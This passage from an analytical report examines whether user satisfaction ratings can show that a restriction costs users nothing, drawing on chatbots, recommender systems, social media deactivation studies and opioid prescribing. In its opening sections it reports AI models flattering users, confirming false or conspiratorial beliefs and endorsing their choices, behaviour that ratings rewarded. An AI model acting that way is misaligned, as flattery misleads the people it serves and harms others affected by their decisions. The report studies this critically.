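More ratings would probably not have prevented the mistake, because people tend to reward flattery. Yet user feedback was also one of the signals OpenAI was watching over the weekend when it changed its mind. Flattery that pleases someone in one answer may irritate them by the twentieth, or the full release may have reached people with different tastes from those in the small test. OpenAI published neither the A/B results nor an estimate of how many people the update harmed. The episode therefore shows that ratings can favour a version its developer soon rejects, but not how far ratings diverge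 from users' welfare.

Restoring the earlier version was like adding a guardrail, because it removed a behavior to prevent harm. The change made ChatGPT worse as measured by the A/B test. If OpenAI had required proof that users would be just as satisfied before it restricted the model, it might have kept the sycophantic version.

OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That could help with users who later regret the advice they took, but it would do little for people like the Claude users who adopted false beliefs and remained pleased with them.

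The fuller account in May included changes that do not depend on satisfaction. OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks. It committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also committed to giving more weight to the judgment of testers who use the model. It planned to let volunteers try some models earlier and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

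### Who may say that satisfied users are wrong?

All this evidence treats some satisfied users as mistaken about what is good for them, and that judgment is open to question. The user who rates an answer knows why she asked, what else she had tried and what she did with the answer, while a researcher who labels it sycophantic has seen only one side of one conversation. If a woman tells a chatbot that she has stopped visiting her brother, and it replies that she was right to, an outsider may see flattery. But she may have reasons going back twenty years that she didn't mention.

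The outsider's standard can also be disputed. Cheng and colleagues relied on Reddit voters' verdicts, which they acknowledge may reflect the norms of a particular group. The maths exam followed a syllabus from Turkey's education ministry. OpenAI judged its update against its own description of how a model should behave. It isn't obvious that any of these should overrule an adult's view of her own life. She may want comfort more than correction, or prefer to let someone else decide, as people do with doctors and accountants. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not harmful in itself, and say the approval they found could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

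This objection has a long tradition behind it. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to interfere with what he does, so long as he harms nobody else. On this view, the woman is entitled to make her own mistakes, and proving that the chatbot gave her poor advice would not give anyone the right to take it away.

Companies could also abuse the freedom to discount ratings. If a company is allowed to dismiss satisfied users as wrong, it can dismiss dissatisfied ones too. It could then cite users' approval when they like a restriction and say the restriction is for their own good when they hate it, so no rating could ever count against it. Such a company could have dismissed everyone who protested the loss of GPT-4o in August 2025 as a victim of flattery.

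The objection has force against a company that restricts its product and then ignores complaints, but much less against someone who doubts the claim that a guardrail did no harm. In that dispute, the company has already overruled its users and is citing their ratings to show that they lost nothing. Suppose a school tightened GPT Tutor until it withheld hints as well as solutions, and students kept rating it highly while their exam scores fell. A critic who pointed to the scores would be helping the students see what the school had taken away, without telling them what they may have.

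The critic still needs a standard by which the students are worse off, but she can often take it from what the students themselves want. Mill allowed that a passer-by may seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. The passer-by needs to know that the bridge is unsafe, but he doesn't need a better idea than the man's of how the man should live.

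Some of the evidence from AI assistants meets this test, because the critic does not claim to know better than the user what the user should want. If a student practises to do well in an exam and ends up less prepared, the practice has failed by her own standard. The Claude users who wrote "I should have listened to my own intuition" were also judging the outcome by their own values.

Cheng and colleagues' participants are a harder case, because nobody asked them to reconsider. After the live experiment, the researchers told everyone whether their model had been set to agree or disagree with them, and could have asked for a second rating then. If people who had just praised the model's fairness lowered their scores on learning that it would have sided with them whatever they had done, their first ratings would have been mistaken by their own judgment. Otherwise, the case for calling them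 mistaken would be weaker.

### Where users' own standards run out

People's goals are often less clear than the wish to stay out of a river. In the maths study, practice and exam scores both counted towards students' final grades. GPT Base raised the practice score by 14 percentage points and lowered the exam score by five. If the two counted equally, GPT Base raised the overall grade from those sessions, and a student who cared only about that grade could have rated it highly without being mistaken. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, says in PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that students tend to use standard AI tools as "a way to get homework done rather than to learn".

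A critic who says such a student was harmed has to say that she ought to care about learning maths. A teacher may reasonably say this to a sixteen-year-old, and Mill exempted children from his principle. A software company has less justification for saying it to an accountant who wants a spreadsheet formula and has no wish to understand it. Even Sharma and colleagues, who worry about users' independence, don't count the loss of a skill as disempowering unless the person needed it to see the world accurately or to act on her values.

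Later judgment has limits too. Someone who lets Claude write a message to his former girlfriend, and regrets it when she blocks him, may be blaming the message for a rejection that any message would have brought. If she had replied warmly, he might have praised the same words. His regret is evidence about Claude's help, but people judge decisions partly by how they turn out, and good help sometimes leads to a bad outcome. Asking him again after a few weeks, when he is calmer, might help, but the outcome would still influence his answer.

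A later judgment is also a poor check when the advice has shaped it. If the woman who stopped visiting her brother was wrong about him, and the chatbot has spent a year agreeing with her, she may now be certain that she was right and grateful for the support. Her approval cannot show whether the chatbot served her well or misled her, because she would probably feel the same way in either case. To tell which, someone would have to find out what her brother actually did.

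A user's goal can sometimes show that an answer failed him when his later judgment does not. Some Claude users who came to believe in conspiracies had asked Claude "am I crazy?" If a man asks this because he wants to know, a false confirmation fails him by his own standard, even if he gives it a thumbs up and never changes his mind. But if he wants only reassurance, he gets what he came for. A critic can still say that it is bad for him to lose his savings and his marriage to a false belief. Most people would agree, including many who dislike paternalism, but the man himself has not made that judgment about his welfare. The critic should say so openly and accept that the judgment needs a stronger defence than an appeal to what the man wanted.

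These difficulties do not arise when someone else is harmed. Mill's principle protects only choices that harm no one but the person making them. Role-players with malicious motives also preferred a chatbot that did as they asked. If the woman's brother had done nothing wrong, he has lost a year of visits, however satisfied she is with the advice.

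## Satisfaction surveys in recommender systems

The fourth premise, that ratings follow benefit, looks stronger for recommender systems than for chatbots that flatter people. Platforms had been choosing videos and posts based on clicks and viewing, and they added satisfaction surveys because people often click on and watch things they don't value. The surveys corrected some of the resulting mistakes. They measure benefit less well when it depends on what a person does away from the platform, or on what everyone else does on it.

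### From clicks to survey answers

YouTube once treated a click as a sign that a viewer would find a video satisfying, but by 2011 it had learned that viewers also clicked on videos that disappointed them. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on a video whose title and thumbnail suggested footage of the match, find a man in his bedroom talking about it, and try another. YouTube would count each disappointing click as a success. In 2012 it began to use watch time as well, and views immediately fell by 20%. If YouTube had measured benefit by views, it would have concluded that the change made the product much worse.

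Watch time was also a flawed measure, because it included time that viewers did not value. In YouTube's account, an engineer admits to having stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Ten minutes on a video that the viewer rates five stars thus add more valued watchtime than forty minutes on one rated three, which add none.

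Meta made a similar change to Reels, Facebook's feed of short videos. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey shown in randomly chosen viewing sessions. The question was "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and users chose from five answers. When Meta's existing rules for guessing people's interests identified a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time.

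### Predicting satisfaction for everyone

Few people answer a survey about any given video, so YouTube and Meta each train a model on the answers they get to predict how everyone else would have answered. YouTube keeps some answers out of the training data and checks the model's predictions against them. Meta weights the answers to correct for nonresponse bias and reduces the five answer options to two. It then trains a small model whose inputs include the main ranking system's existing predictions of what a user will do with a video.

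Meta published three accuracy figures for the old rules and three for the new model. Together they imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos matched the user's interests, so we can calculate how each would classify 1,000 videos.

| Of 1,000 videos, about 393 of which match | Old rules | Model trained on survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Matches found | 178 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |
| Videos wrongly counted as matches | 191 | 151 |

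The model is clearly better, though it still misses a third of the matches. Meta tested it on more than ten million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The rise in ratings is the least surprising result, since Meta had trained the model to predict answers to the same question. Violations of the platform's content rules also fell by 0.34%, a small drop but harder to attribute to the training.

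Predicted satisfaction is weaker evidence about a guardrail than real survey answers. Suppose a platform stops recommending videos about fasting to protect people with eating disorders. A man who fasts for religious reasons now sees cookery videos instead. He watches a few to the end, and the model predicts that he would give them four stars. That may be right, but neither the model nor the survey behind it measures whether he misses the fasting videos.

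### Choosing the question

Even a survey that reaches the right people can measure the wrong thing. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared three survey questions to find which best predicted whether someone would come back to watch videos the next day. Meta put the questions to users of a large social media platform in 18 countries and collected about 199,000 answers in all.

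Without survey answers, Bakhshi and colleagues' model predicted this correctly 78% of the time. Adding people's answers about how likely they were to come back for similar posts raised the figure to 83%. Answers to "Was this video worth your time?" left it at 78%, and answers to the question about matching interests barely raised it. The researchers then used the question about coming back to adjust the platform's ranking in a 14-day experiment. Sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, but reports of bad content fell by about 1.4% and "not interested" taps by 2.6%. Those declines suggest the survey helped the platform show people fewer videos they disliked.

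Of the three questions, "Was this video worth your time?" is the closest to a question about benefit, but it did not help predict whether people would return. Answers to it correlated with answers about returning (0.63), so people were not judging something entirely different. But a company that picks its survey question by how well it predicts return will end up with another forecast of use, and people can correctly expect to keep using something that harms them, as smokers do. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only the short term and do not establish longer-run value to users.

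### Why more use can mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a person who keeps watching for longer than she wants to. The paper compares her to a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. A host who takes this as a request for more will refill the bowl, although the guest may have been hoping he would move it out of reach.

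In the model, a user has an impulsive side and a considered side. Each video is worth *v* to her considered side for as long as she still wants to watch, and it takes time that would have been worth *W* to her elsewhere. After each video there is a probability *q* that she still wants another. Once she has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to her, but there is a probability *p* each time that the last one appealed to her impulsive side and she watches the next one anyway. On average, she watches

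1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

videos, and her net benefit is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

In both formulas, the first part covers the videos she wanted and the second covers the ones she didn't. Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. She wants five videos on average and gains one unit from each, then loses one unit for every video after that. The table shows what happens as the platform finds videos that are harder to stop watching but no better.

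| Chance that impulse keeps her watching (*p*) | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

Her use doubles while her benefit falls to zero. In the last row, she foresees that a visit would leave her worse off, so she stays away. The company sees only the number of videos she watches, so she looks to it like an increasingly keen user who suddenly quits for no reason.

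Longer sessions can also benefit the user. If the platform instead finds videos that hold her considered interest for longer, so that *q* rises to 0.9 while *p* stays at zero, she again watches ten videos, but her benefit is ten. Session length alone cannot distinguish this case from the one in which she gains nothing.

The same arithmetic applies to a guardrail such as a reminder to take a break. If the reminder lowers *p* from 5/6 to 0.5, she watches six videos instead of ten and her benefit rises from zero to four. A company that judged the reminder by use would record a 40% drop in viewing.

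A survey could get this right by asking her about videos chosen at random. She would say she had wanted all of them when *p* was zero but only half of them when it was 5/6. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest asking people how long they had meant to stay, or checking whether satisfaction falls in the longest sessions. These methods work only if she answers the survey thoughtfully, and someone who taps five stars to get to the next video is probably still acting on impulse.

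The model also assumes that a user's considered preferences are her real ones. That is reasonable for someone who regrets how she spent her evening, but a nurse who gets home after a twelve-hour shift may want to watch silly videos until she falls asleep, and she might deny it in a survey the next morning.

### Restrictions that took time to pay off

Some platforms have tested restrictions for long enough to compare their early and later effects. Facebook's data scientists tried sending people only the few most relevant notifications, such as those they predicted a user would rate five out of five. According to the team's account, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), people visited Facebook less at first. But the team suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use it more, so it continued the experiment for a year. Visits slowly recovered and ended up higher than with the usual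 notifications, and satisfaction also rose.

The account gives no figures for the size of either change, but it is a good example of a case where satisfaction was a better guide for a company than early use. If the team had stopped after a few weeks and looked only at visits, it would have concluded that the restriction was a mistake.

Meta (2022) sent Instagram notifications mainly to people who were likely to change their behaviour in response. It reports sending substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement, though a small decline may have gone undetected.

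When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with leaving them alone. In 2019 it began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and Americans spent 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to. Because few viewers had found these videos satisfying, any loss to those who did would barely affect an average satisfaction rating.

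These experiments make it less likely that restrictions necessarily drive users away from a platform, but they are a poor guide to guardrails that withhold something people came for. Almost everyone finds too many notifications annoying, so removing the excess leaves few people worse off. A person whose chatbot stops answering questions about her medication, however, has no reason to become happier with it over the following year. If average satisfaction recovers in that case, it may be because users like her have left.

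### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how far engagement-based ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, using a browser extension that hid those tweets in the meantime, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, saying how each made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

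The table shows how the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see more such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
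| Wish to see more such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that this ranking made people spend more time on the platform. But when asked, participants said they liked its choices only slightly more than a plain list of the newest tweets, and they liked its political choices less, a problem that the time they spent on the platform did not show.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on the answers. They gave each tweet one point if the participant wanted more like it, zero if she was indifferent and minus one if she didn't, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility, and more happiness.

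But the hostility fell almost entirely because readers saw fewer attacks on their own side. A left-leaning reader would see fewer tweets from conservatives and fewer attacks on the left, but about as many attacks on conservatives as before. When YouTube began promoting the videos that its surveys predicted people would find most gratifying, critics similarly worried that this could trap viewers among like-minded opinions, Arab News reported.

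The side effect may be avoidable. When tweets had equal scores, the researchers chose between them at random. In another version, they broke ties by choosing the tweet less hostile towards the other side, which greatly reduced hostile tweets without showing people more from their own side. They also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to include. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the researchers captured their feeds at a single moment.

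Even so, it shows a limit of using ratings to measure harm. Readers' answers were good at filtering out attacks on the readers themselves but poor at filtering out attacks on others. If a platform added a guardrail against both, its users might be less satisfied each time it removed an attack on their opponents. The people who were no longer attacked would benefit, but they would not be rating those feeds.

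### Paying people to leave Facebook

To see whether satisfaction with a platform tracks welfare, researchers can pay people to stop using it and measure both. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited 2,743 American Facebook users in autumn 2018 and asked how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The researchers randomly chose some of the 61% who named less than $102 and paid them $102 to deactivate, while the rest of that group carried on as normal.

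Deactivating Facebook freed an average of 60 minutes a day, and people spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, which is 25% to 40% of the typical effect of psychological treatments such as self-help and therapy. They also knew less about the news. About 80% said deactivating had been good for them. Several weeks after the experiment, the people who had deactivated were using the Facebook app 22% less than the comparison group.

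People who had left Facebook did not change their overall opinion of it. They were more likely to say that it helps people follow the news and that people would miss it if they used it less, which offset their more critical answers. A product satisfaction survey is closer to these opinion questions than to questions about happiness and anxiety. If Facebook had asked these people only what they thought of it, the company could have missed the improvement in how they felt and the lasting drop in how much they used it.

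Some of the evidence favors Facebook. The median user wanted $100 to give it up for four weeks. After a month without it, the price people asked for another four weeks fell by at most 14%, so most still valued it highly once they knew what life was like without it. Allcott and colleagues say it isn't clear whether the well-being answers or the prices are the better measure of welfare. A woman might sensibly accept a little more anxiety to see photographs of her grandchildren, and then her high opinion of Facebook would not be mistaken.

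A much larger experiment confirmed that the gain in well-being is also small. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They paid some to deactivate for six weeks and the others for one. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the number of outcomes tested. Psychological treatments, by comparison, improve emotional state by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Other phone apps took up most of the time freed from Facebook and all of the time freed from Instagram.

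Meta ran its own deactivation study in 2020, according to court filings by US school districts suing it. The Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025) quotes an internal document's finding that people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The filings allege that Meta then called off further work and internally dismissed the findings as tainted. Participants in any such study know they have left the platform, and some may report feeling better because they expect to. The 2020 election experiment reduced this risk by having everyone deactivate for at least a week, but could not rule it out.

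### When everyone else is on the platform

All these experiments removed individuals from a platform that their friends kept using. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen if the friends left too. They gave more than 1,000 American college students a series of choices about deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. A random draw determined whether a choice would be carried out for real money, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

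| Average value that users put on four weeks of… | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| their own access, with others still on it | $55 | $47 |
| their own access, with other participants also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| the platform's presence among all participants on campus, themselves included | −$24 | −$6 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave the platform on their own but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave together. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use something because others do, although they would prefer it not to exist. Among users who wanted the platform switched off for everyone, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Many students who didn't use the platforms would also have paid for everyone to leave, including 83% of those who were not on TikTok. The researchers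 did not find this pattern for Maps, which they included as an app with no social side, and only 5% wanted to live in a world without it.

An ordinary satisfaction survey cannot detect this kind of loss, because each person rates the product while everyone else is still using it. Suppose a student's well-being would be ten if nobody in her year used an app. If everyone else uses it, her well-being is seven if she joins and four if she doesn't. She joins, and if asked whether the app is worth having, she can truthfully say yes, because without it she would drop from seven to four. But she is still three points worse off than if nobody used it, and a question about her own use would not measure that loss.

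Randomly assigning individuals doesn't help either. If a company took the app away from her and a few others, they would each lose three points, and the company would conclude that the app was good for its users. But if it took the app away from everyone in her year, each student like her would gain three points.

Testing on a small share of users could make some guardrails look worse than they would be if everyone had them. If Instagram tried a night-time block on a random 1% of teenagers, most of them would miss whatever their friends said after ten o'clock, and they would have good reason to rate the block badly. They would miss much less if it applied to everyone. A small test can also make a guardrail look less harmful than it would be. A limit on group messages might do little harm to one teenager whose friends can pass on the news, but a great deal to a whole class that has no other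 way to organise itself.

A company could test the guardrail by assigning it to whole schools or towns at random and comparing them. It could also ask people directly about a restriction that applied to everyone, but the answers would depend on how it asked. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked TikTok users whether they would prefer a world without TikTok, 33% said yes, but 60% put a negative value on TikTok when money was involved. Among Instagram users, 57% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, and 46% put a negative value on it when money was involved.

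College students may also be unusually sensitive to what their friends are doing, and a four-week break on one campus is very different from a world without the platform. Not everyone on the campus would have welcomed the break either. Instagram's users would have paid an average of $6 to switch it off for everyone, but 54% of them did not put a negative value on the platform and had no wish to pay.

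## Patient satisfaction, health outcomes and limits on prescribing

Medicine is a stricter test of the fourth premise than social media, because insurers and governments record hospital admissions, overdoses and deaths, and researchers can compare these records with patients' survey answers. Doctors have cut back on prescribing opioids and antibiotics for safety reasons, and researchers have used satisfaction surveys to judge what patients lost as a result. These cuts are the closest parallels to a guardrail on an AI system.

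### Satisfied patients and the risk of death

Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, followed 51,946 adults from a nationally representative American survey who had recently seen a doctor. In the first year, participants reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated all their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers split participants into four groups by satisfaction and looked at the care each group received the following year. They also checked death records for 36,428 participants over an average of 3.9 years.

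The table compares the most satisfied group with the least satisfied, adjusted for age, income, insurance, smoking, health and earlier use of medical care.

| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of an emergency department visit | −8% | −16% to 0% |
| Odds of a hospital admission | +12% | +2% to +23% |
| Total spending | +8.8% | +1.6% to +16.6% |
| Spending on prescription drugs | +9.1% | +2.3% to +16.4% |
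| Risk of death | +26% | +5% to +53% |

Fenton and colleagues suggest that some doctors keep patients happy by agreeing to tests and drugs that do little good and occasionally do harm. But the risk of death didn't rise steadily with satisfaction. It was about the same in the two middle groups as in the least satisfied group, and was higher only among the most satisfied patients.

An obvious objection is that sicker patients see their doctors more often and come to like them. A man with heart failure who visits his cardiologist every month may rate her ten out of ten, and he is more likely than most people to be hospitalized or die within four years. He would add to the association between satisfaction and poor outcomes even if her care had prolonged his life.

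Fenton and colleagues answered that the most satisfied patients reported better physical and mental health than the least satisfied. They also found that the extra risk of death rose from 26% to 44% when they left out the sickest people, judged by self-rated health and number of chronic diseases. The rise itself means little, since the confidence interval around the 44% runs from 10% to 88%, but the association clearly did not disappear. However, the list of chronic diseases did not include cancer, so some very ill people may have remained in the healthier sample.

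In *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019) re-examined the question using data on 92,952 people from the same survey, 907 of whom died within two years. They adjusted for illness in stages to see whether the association would shrink.

| Adjusted for | Odds of death, most satisfied compared with least |
|---|---|
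| Age, sex, race, education, income, region and insurance | 9% lower (27% lower to 14% higher) |
| The same, plus people's reports of their physical and mental health | 57% higher (25% to 98% higher) |
| The same, plus smoking, chronic diseases and use of medical care | 59% higher (26% to 102% higher) |

The association appeared only after the researchers adjusted for health, and further adjustment did not weaken it, as it should have if hidden illness had produced the earlier result. Replacing the count of diseases with individual conditions, including cancer, also made little difference. The association held only for women, a result that Jerant and colleagues treat with caution because they had not predicted it.

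Optimism could also explain the pattern. The health measures in the second row are people's own opinions, and an optimistic person may rate both her health and her doctor highly. Imagine two women who both describe their health as "good". One is an optimist with a weak heart who thinks her doctor is wonderful. The other has a sound heart and is critical of everyone, including her doctor. Among people who report the same health, the more satisfied would then tend to be sicker, and more of them would die even if their doctors did nothing wrong. The measures in the third row should reduce this problem but may not remove it. Fenton and colleagues acknowledged that some people may simply be more inclined to be satisfied.

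The reanalysis shares a survey, several years of data and three researchers with the original, so it is also not an independent replication. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that satisfying patients raises their risk of death. But neither study supports the idea that the patients most satisfied with their care benefit most from it.

### Why better-rated hospitals can still have fewer deaths

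By contrast, Center for Health Journalism's *Despite benefits, can patient satisfaction scores lead us astray?* (2016) reports that Harvard researchers found lower death and readmission rates at US hospitals that patients rated more highly, after adjusting for each hospital's size, ownership, teaching status and whether it had an intensive care unit. Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) reviewed 55 studies and found that better patient experience was generally associated with safer and more effective care. A doctor who explains things well can directly improve some of the outcomes in that literature, such as whether patients take their medicines.

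Some studies of individual patients also support the use of satisfaction measures. *Racial and ethnic disparities in self-reported general and mental health status* cites a lung cancer study in which White, Hispanic and Asian patients who reported better experiences with their specialists were less likely to die.

The wording of the questions can explain only a little of the conflict. The hospital survey's questions are mostly about experience, meaning what happened, while those in a pure satisfaction survey are about whether the patient liked it. "Does your doctor know important information about you?" is harder to answer out of goodwill alone than "Do you like your doctor?" But Fenton and colleagues took their questions from the same family of surveys, and "how often did your doctor listen carefully?" is also about experience.

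Which groups are being compared matters more. The invented figures below describe two hospitals with 1,000 patients each. Hospital A gives better care. In both hospitals, very ill patients get more attention and give higher ratings.

| | Patients | Average rating | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, less ill | 900 | 9.0 | 9 |
| Hospital A, very ill | 100 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Hospital B, less ill | 900 | 8.0 | 18 |
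| Hospital B, very ill | 100 | 8.5 | 15 |

Within each hospital, patients who give higher ratings are far more likely to die. Yet Hospital A has both the higher average rating (9.05 against 8.05) and the lower death rate (1.9% against 3.3%). Even with correct calculations, a researcher comparing patients and a researcher comparing hospitals would reach opposite conclusions.

Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, examined whether doctors get better ratings by providing care that does no good, such as brain scans for simple headaches or prostate tests for men of 75 and over. They measured how much of this care the patients of 100,743 American primary care professionals received, then took the ratings from a separate and much smaller sample of those professionals' patients. Because the samples hardly overlapped,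 an association could not arise simply from individual patients who both sought out tests and liked their doctors.

The researchers sorted the professionals into ten groups by how much low-value care their patients received. On most questions, no two groups' average ratings differed by more than 0.058 points out of ten. The exception was waiting times, which patients who received the most low-value care rated 0.448 points lower. These results are evidence against the theory that useless care increases satisfaction. They also suggest that doctors can stop ordering useless tests without losing much approval from patients.

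In an earlier study, though, Jerant and colleagues found that patients were less satisfied when a doctor denied their requests. Both findings can be true if only a few of a doctor's patients ask for something and don't get it. Their dissatisfaction would then barely change the average, much as a few blocked users barely change the average in a survey of all of a chatbot's users.

This research compared patients, doctors or hospitals as they were and did not directly test a restriction. Cases where doctors withheld something are better evidence of whether steady satisfaction means that a restriction did no harm.

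### Fewer opioids after surgery

In spring 2016, surgeons at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire learned of new guidelines on how many opioid pills to prescribe after five common operations, including hernia repair and gallbladder removal. Louie and colleagues (2019) compared patients' ratings from before and after surgeons learned of the guidelines. *Decreased postop opioid prescribing not linked to patient's satisfaction with surgeon* (Mathias, 2019) gives the main figures.

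| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who received an opioid prescription | 90.2% | 72.8% |
| Average pills per prescription | 28.3 | 13.3 |
| Average rating of the surgeon, out of ten | 9.70 | 9.65 |
| Average overall rating, out of ten | 9.55 | 9.59 |
| Survey responses | 37 | 68 |

Richard Barth, the senior researcher, told Chander of Reuters Health that his team had cut prescribing dramatically and "there was no change in patient satisfaction levels". The 105 responses are weak evidence for this, since the 11 surgeons had performed 996 operations. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the surgeons' rating would run from a loss of 0.45 points to a gain of 0.35. If one patient in ten had marked the surgeon down by four points, the average would have fallen by 0.4 points, too little for the survey to detect reliably.

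Dinerstein (2019), in *Surgeons, Opioids & Patient Satisfaction*, noted other weaknesses. The median rating was ten in both periods, so at least half of the respondents in each period gave the highest possible rating. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not tell which respondents had received fewer pills. It also did not show how much pain respondents were in.

Even so, Barth was probably right that patients lost little. His team had already found that surgeons were prescribing more pills than patients took. He told FierceHealthcare that only three patients needed a refill after the cut, about as many as before. Staff had also explained before surgery that many people manage without opioids, and that anyone who needed them could have them. The refill count is stronger evidence than the ratings because it doesn't depend on who returns a questionnaire, although some people will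 put up with pain rather than call a surgeon.

Surgeons across Michigan saw similar results when they cut the average prescription from 26 pills to 18. Michigan Medicine's *How a State's Surgeons Cut Down on Opioids* reports that patients' ratings of both pain and satisfaction stayed the same. Patients said they took only half of what they received, before and after the change. If that is accurate, the average patient went from taking about 13 pills to about nine, so the change reduced the number of pills taken as well as the number left over. The researchers partly credit better advice about pain and about other ways to relieve it. The steady pain ratings are the reassuring part, because they suggest that people took fewer pills without hurting more.

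*Association of postoperative opioid prescription size and patient satisfaction* reports the same result in a larger sample of 1,520 surgical patients. The estimated chance of being highly satisfied was 83% for the smallest prescription and 85% for one thirty times as large. *Impact of opioid-free analgesia on pain severity and patient satisfaction after discharge* cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of others, in which opioids prescribed at discharge did not improve pain control after minor and moderate operations but did cause more harm. If opioids do little for their pain, patients have no reason to be less satisfied when they are prescribed fewer.

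*Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) reports on a New York hospital that cut opioid prescribing after keyhole hip surgery by 56.5%. On a scale from one to five, patients rated how well staff had controlled their pain. The average was 4.78 among 88 patients before the cut and 4.76 among 25 patients after it. The 95% confidence interval for the change, calculated from the published spread of the ratings, runs from a loss of roughly 0.24 points to a gain of 0.20.

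Unlike many researchers in this field, Bloom and colleagues named a threshold, 0.345 points, and their result rules out a loss that large. But the threshold estimates the measurement error in one person's score, not how much pain a patient would mind. And their formula gives exactly 0.345 when used with the spread of ratings among the 25 patients treated after the change, so they appear to have calculated the threshold from the results instead of fixing a non-inferiority margin in advance.

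A more important limitation is that the Dartmouth study did not include surgery for chronic pain. Steven Cohen, a pain specialist who was not involved in the study, told Chander that patients who have such surgery are the most likely to be taking opioids, and that cutting their prescriptions might have produced a different result.

More recent research has relied less on satisfaction. Danford (2025) reports on a randomised trial with 143 surgical clinicians and more than 20,000 patients in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Monthly feedback made the clinicians follow prescribing guidelines more closely, and patients could manage their pain as well as before. Asking thousands of patients whether they could cope with their pain provides much better evidence than collecting 105 opinions of a surgeon.

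### The pain questions in the US hospital survey

Satisfaction surveys had become part of the argument over opioids. For years, the standard American hospital survey asked patients how often staff controlled their pain well and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. Medicare, the government insurance programme for older people, used the answers to help set hospitals' payments. Critics said this gave doctors a reason to prescribe opioids. Cohen told Chander that people had mistaken "the need to address pain to mean taking opioids".

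Many doctors believed that prescribing opioids raised their patient satisfaction scores. Bloom and colleagues cite a survey in which half of emergency physicians thought that patients were more satisfied when they received opioids. Some evidence supported this belief. Sites (2018), in *Prescription Opioid Use and Satisfaction With Care*, found that people with bone, joint or muscle conditions who used prescription opioids were more likely to be highly satisfied with their care. This doesn't show that the opioids caused their satisfaction, since a patient who trusts her doctor may be both more satisfied and more willing to take what he prescribes.

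In 2016, the agency that runs Medicare decided to drop the pain questions from its payment formula to remove any financial pressure to prescribe opioids, though it maintained that nobody had shown that withholding them lowered a hospital's scores. In January 2018, it replaced the questions with new ones about how often staff had talked to patients about their pain, which it stopped asking in October 2019.

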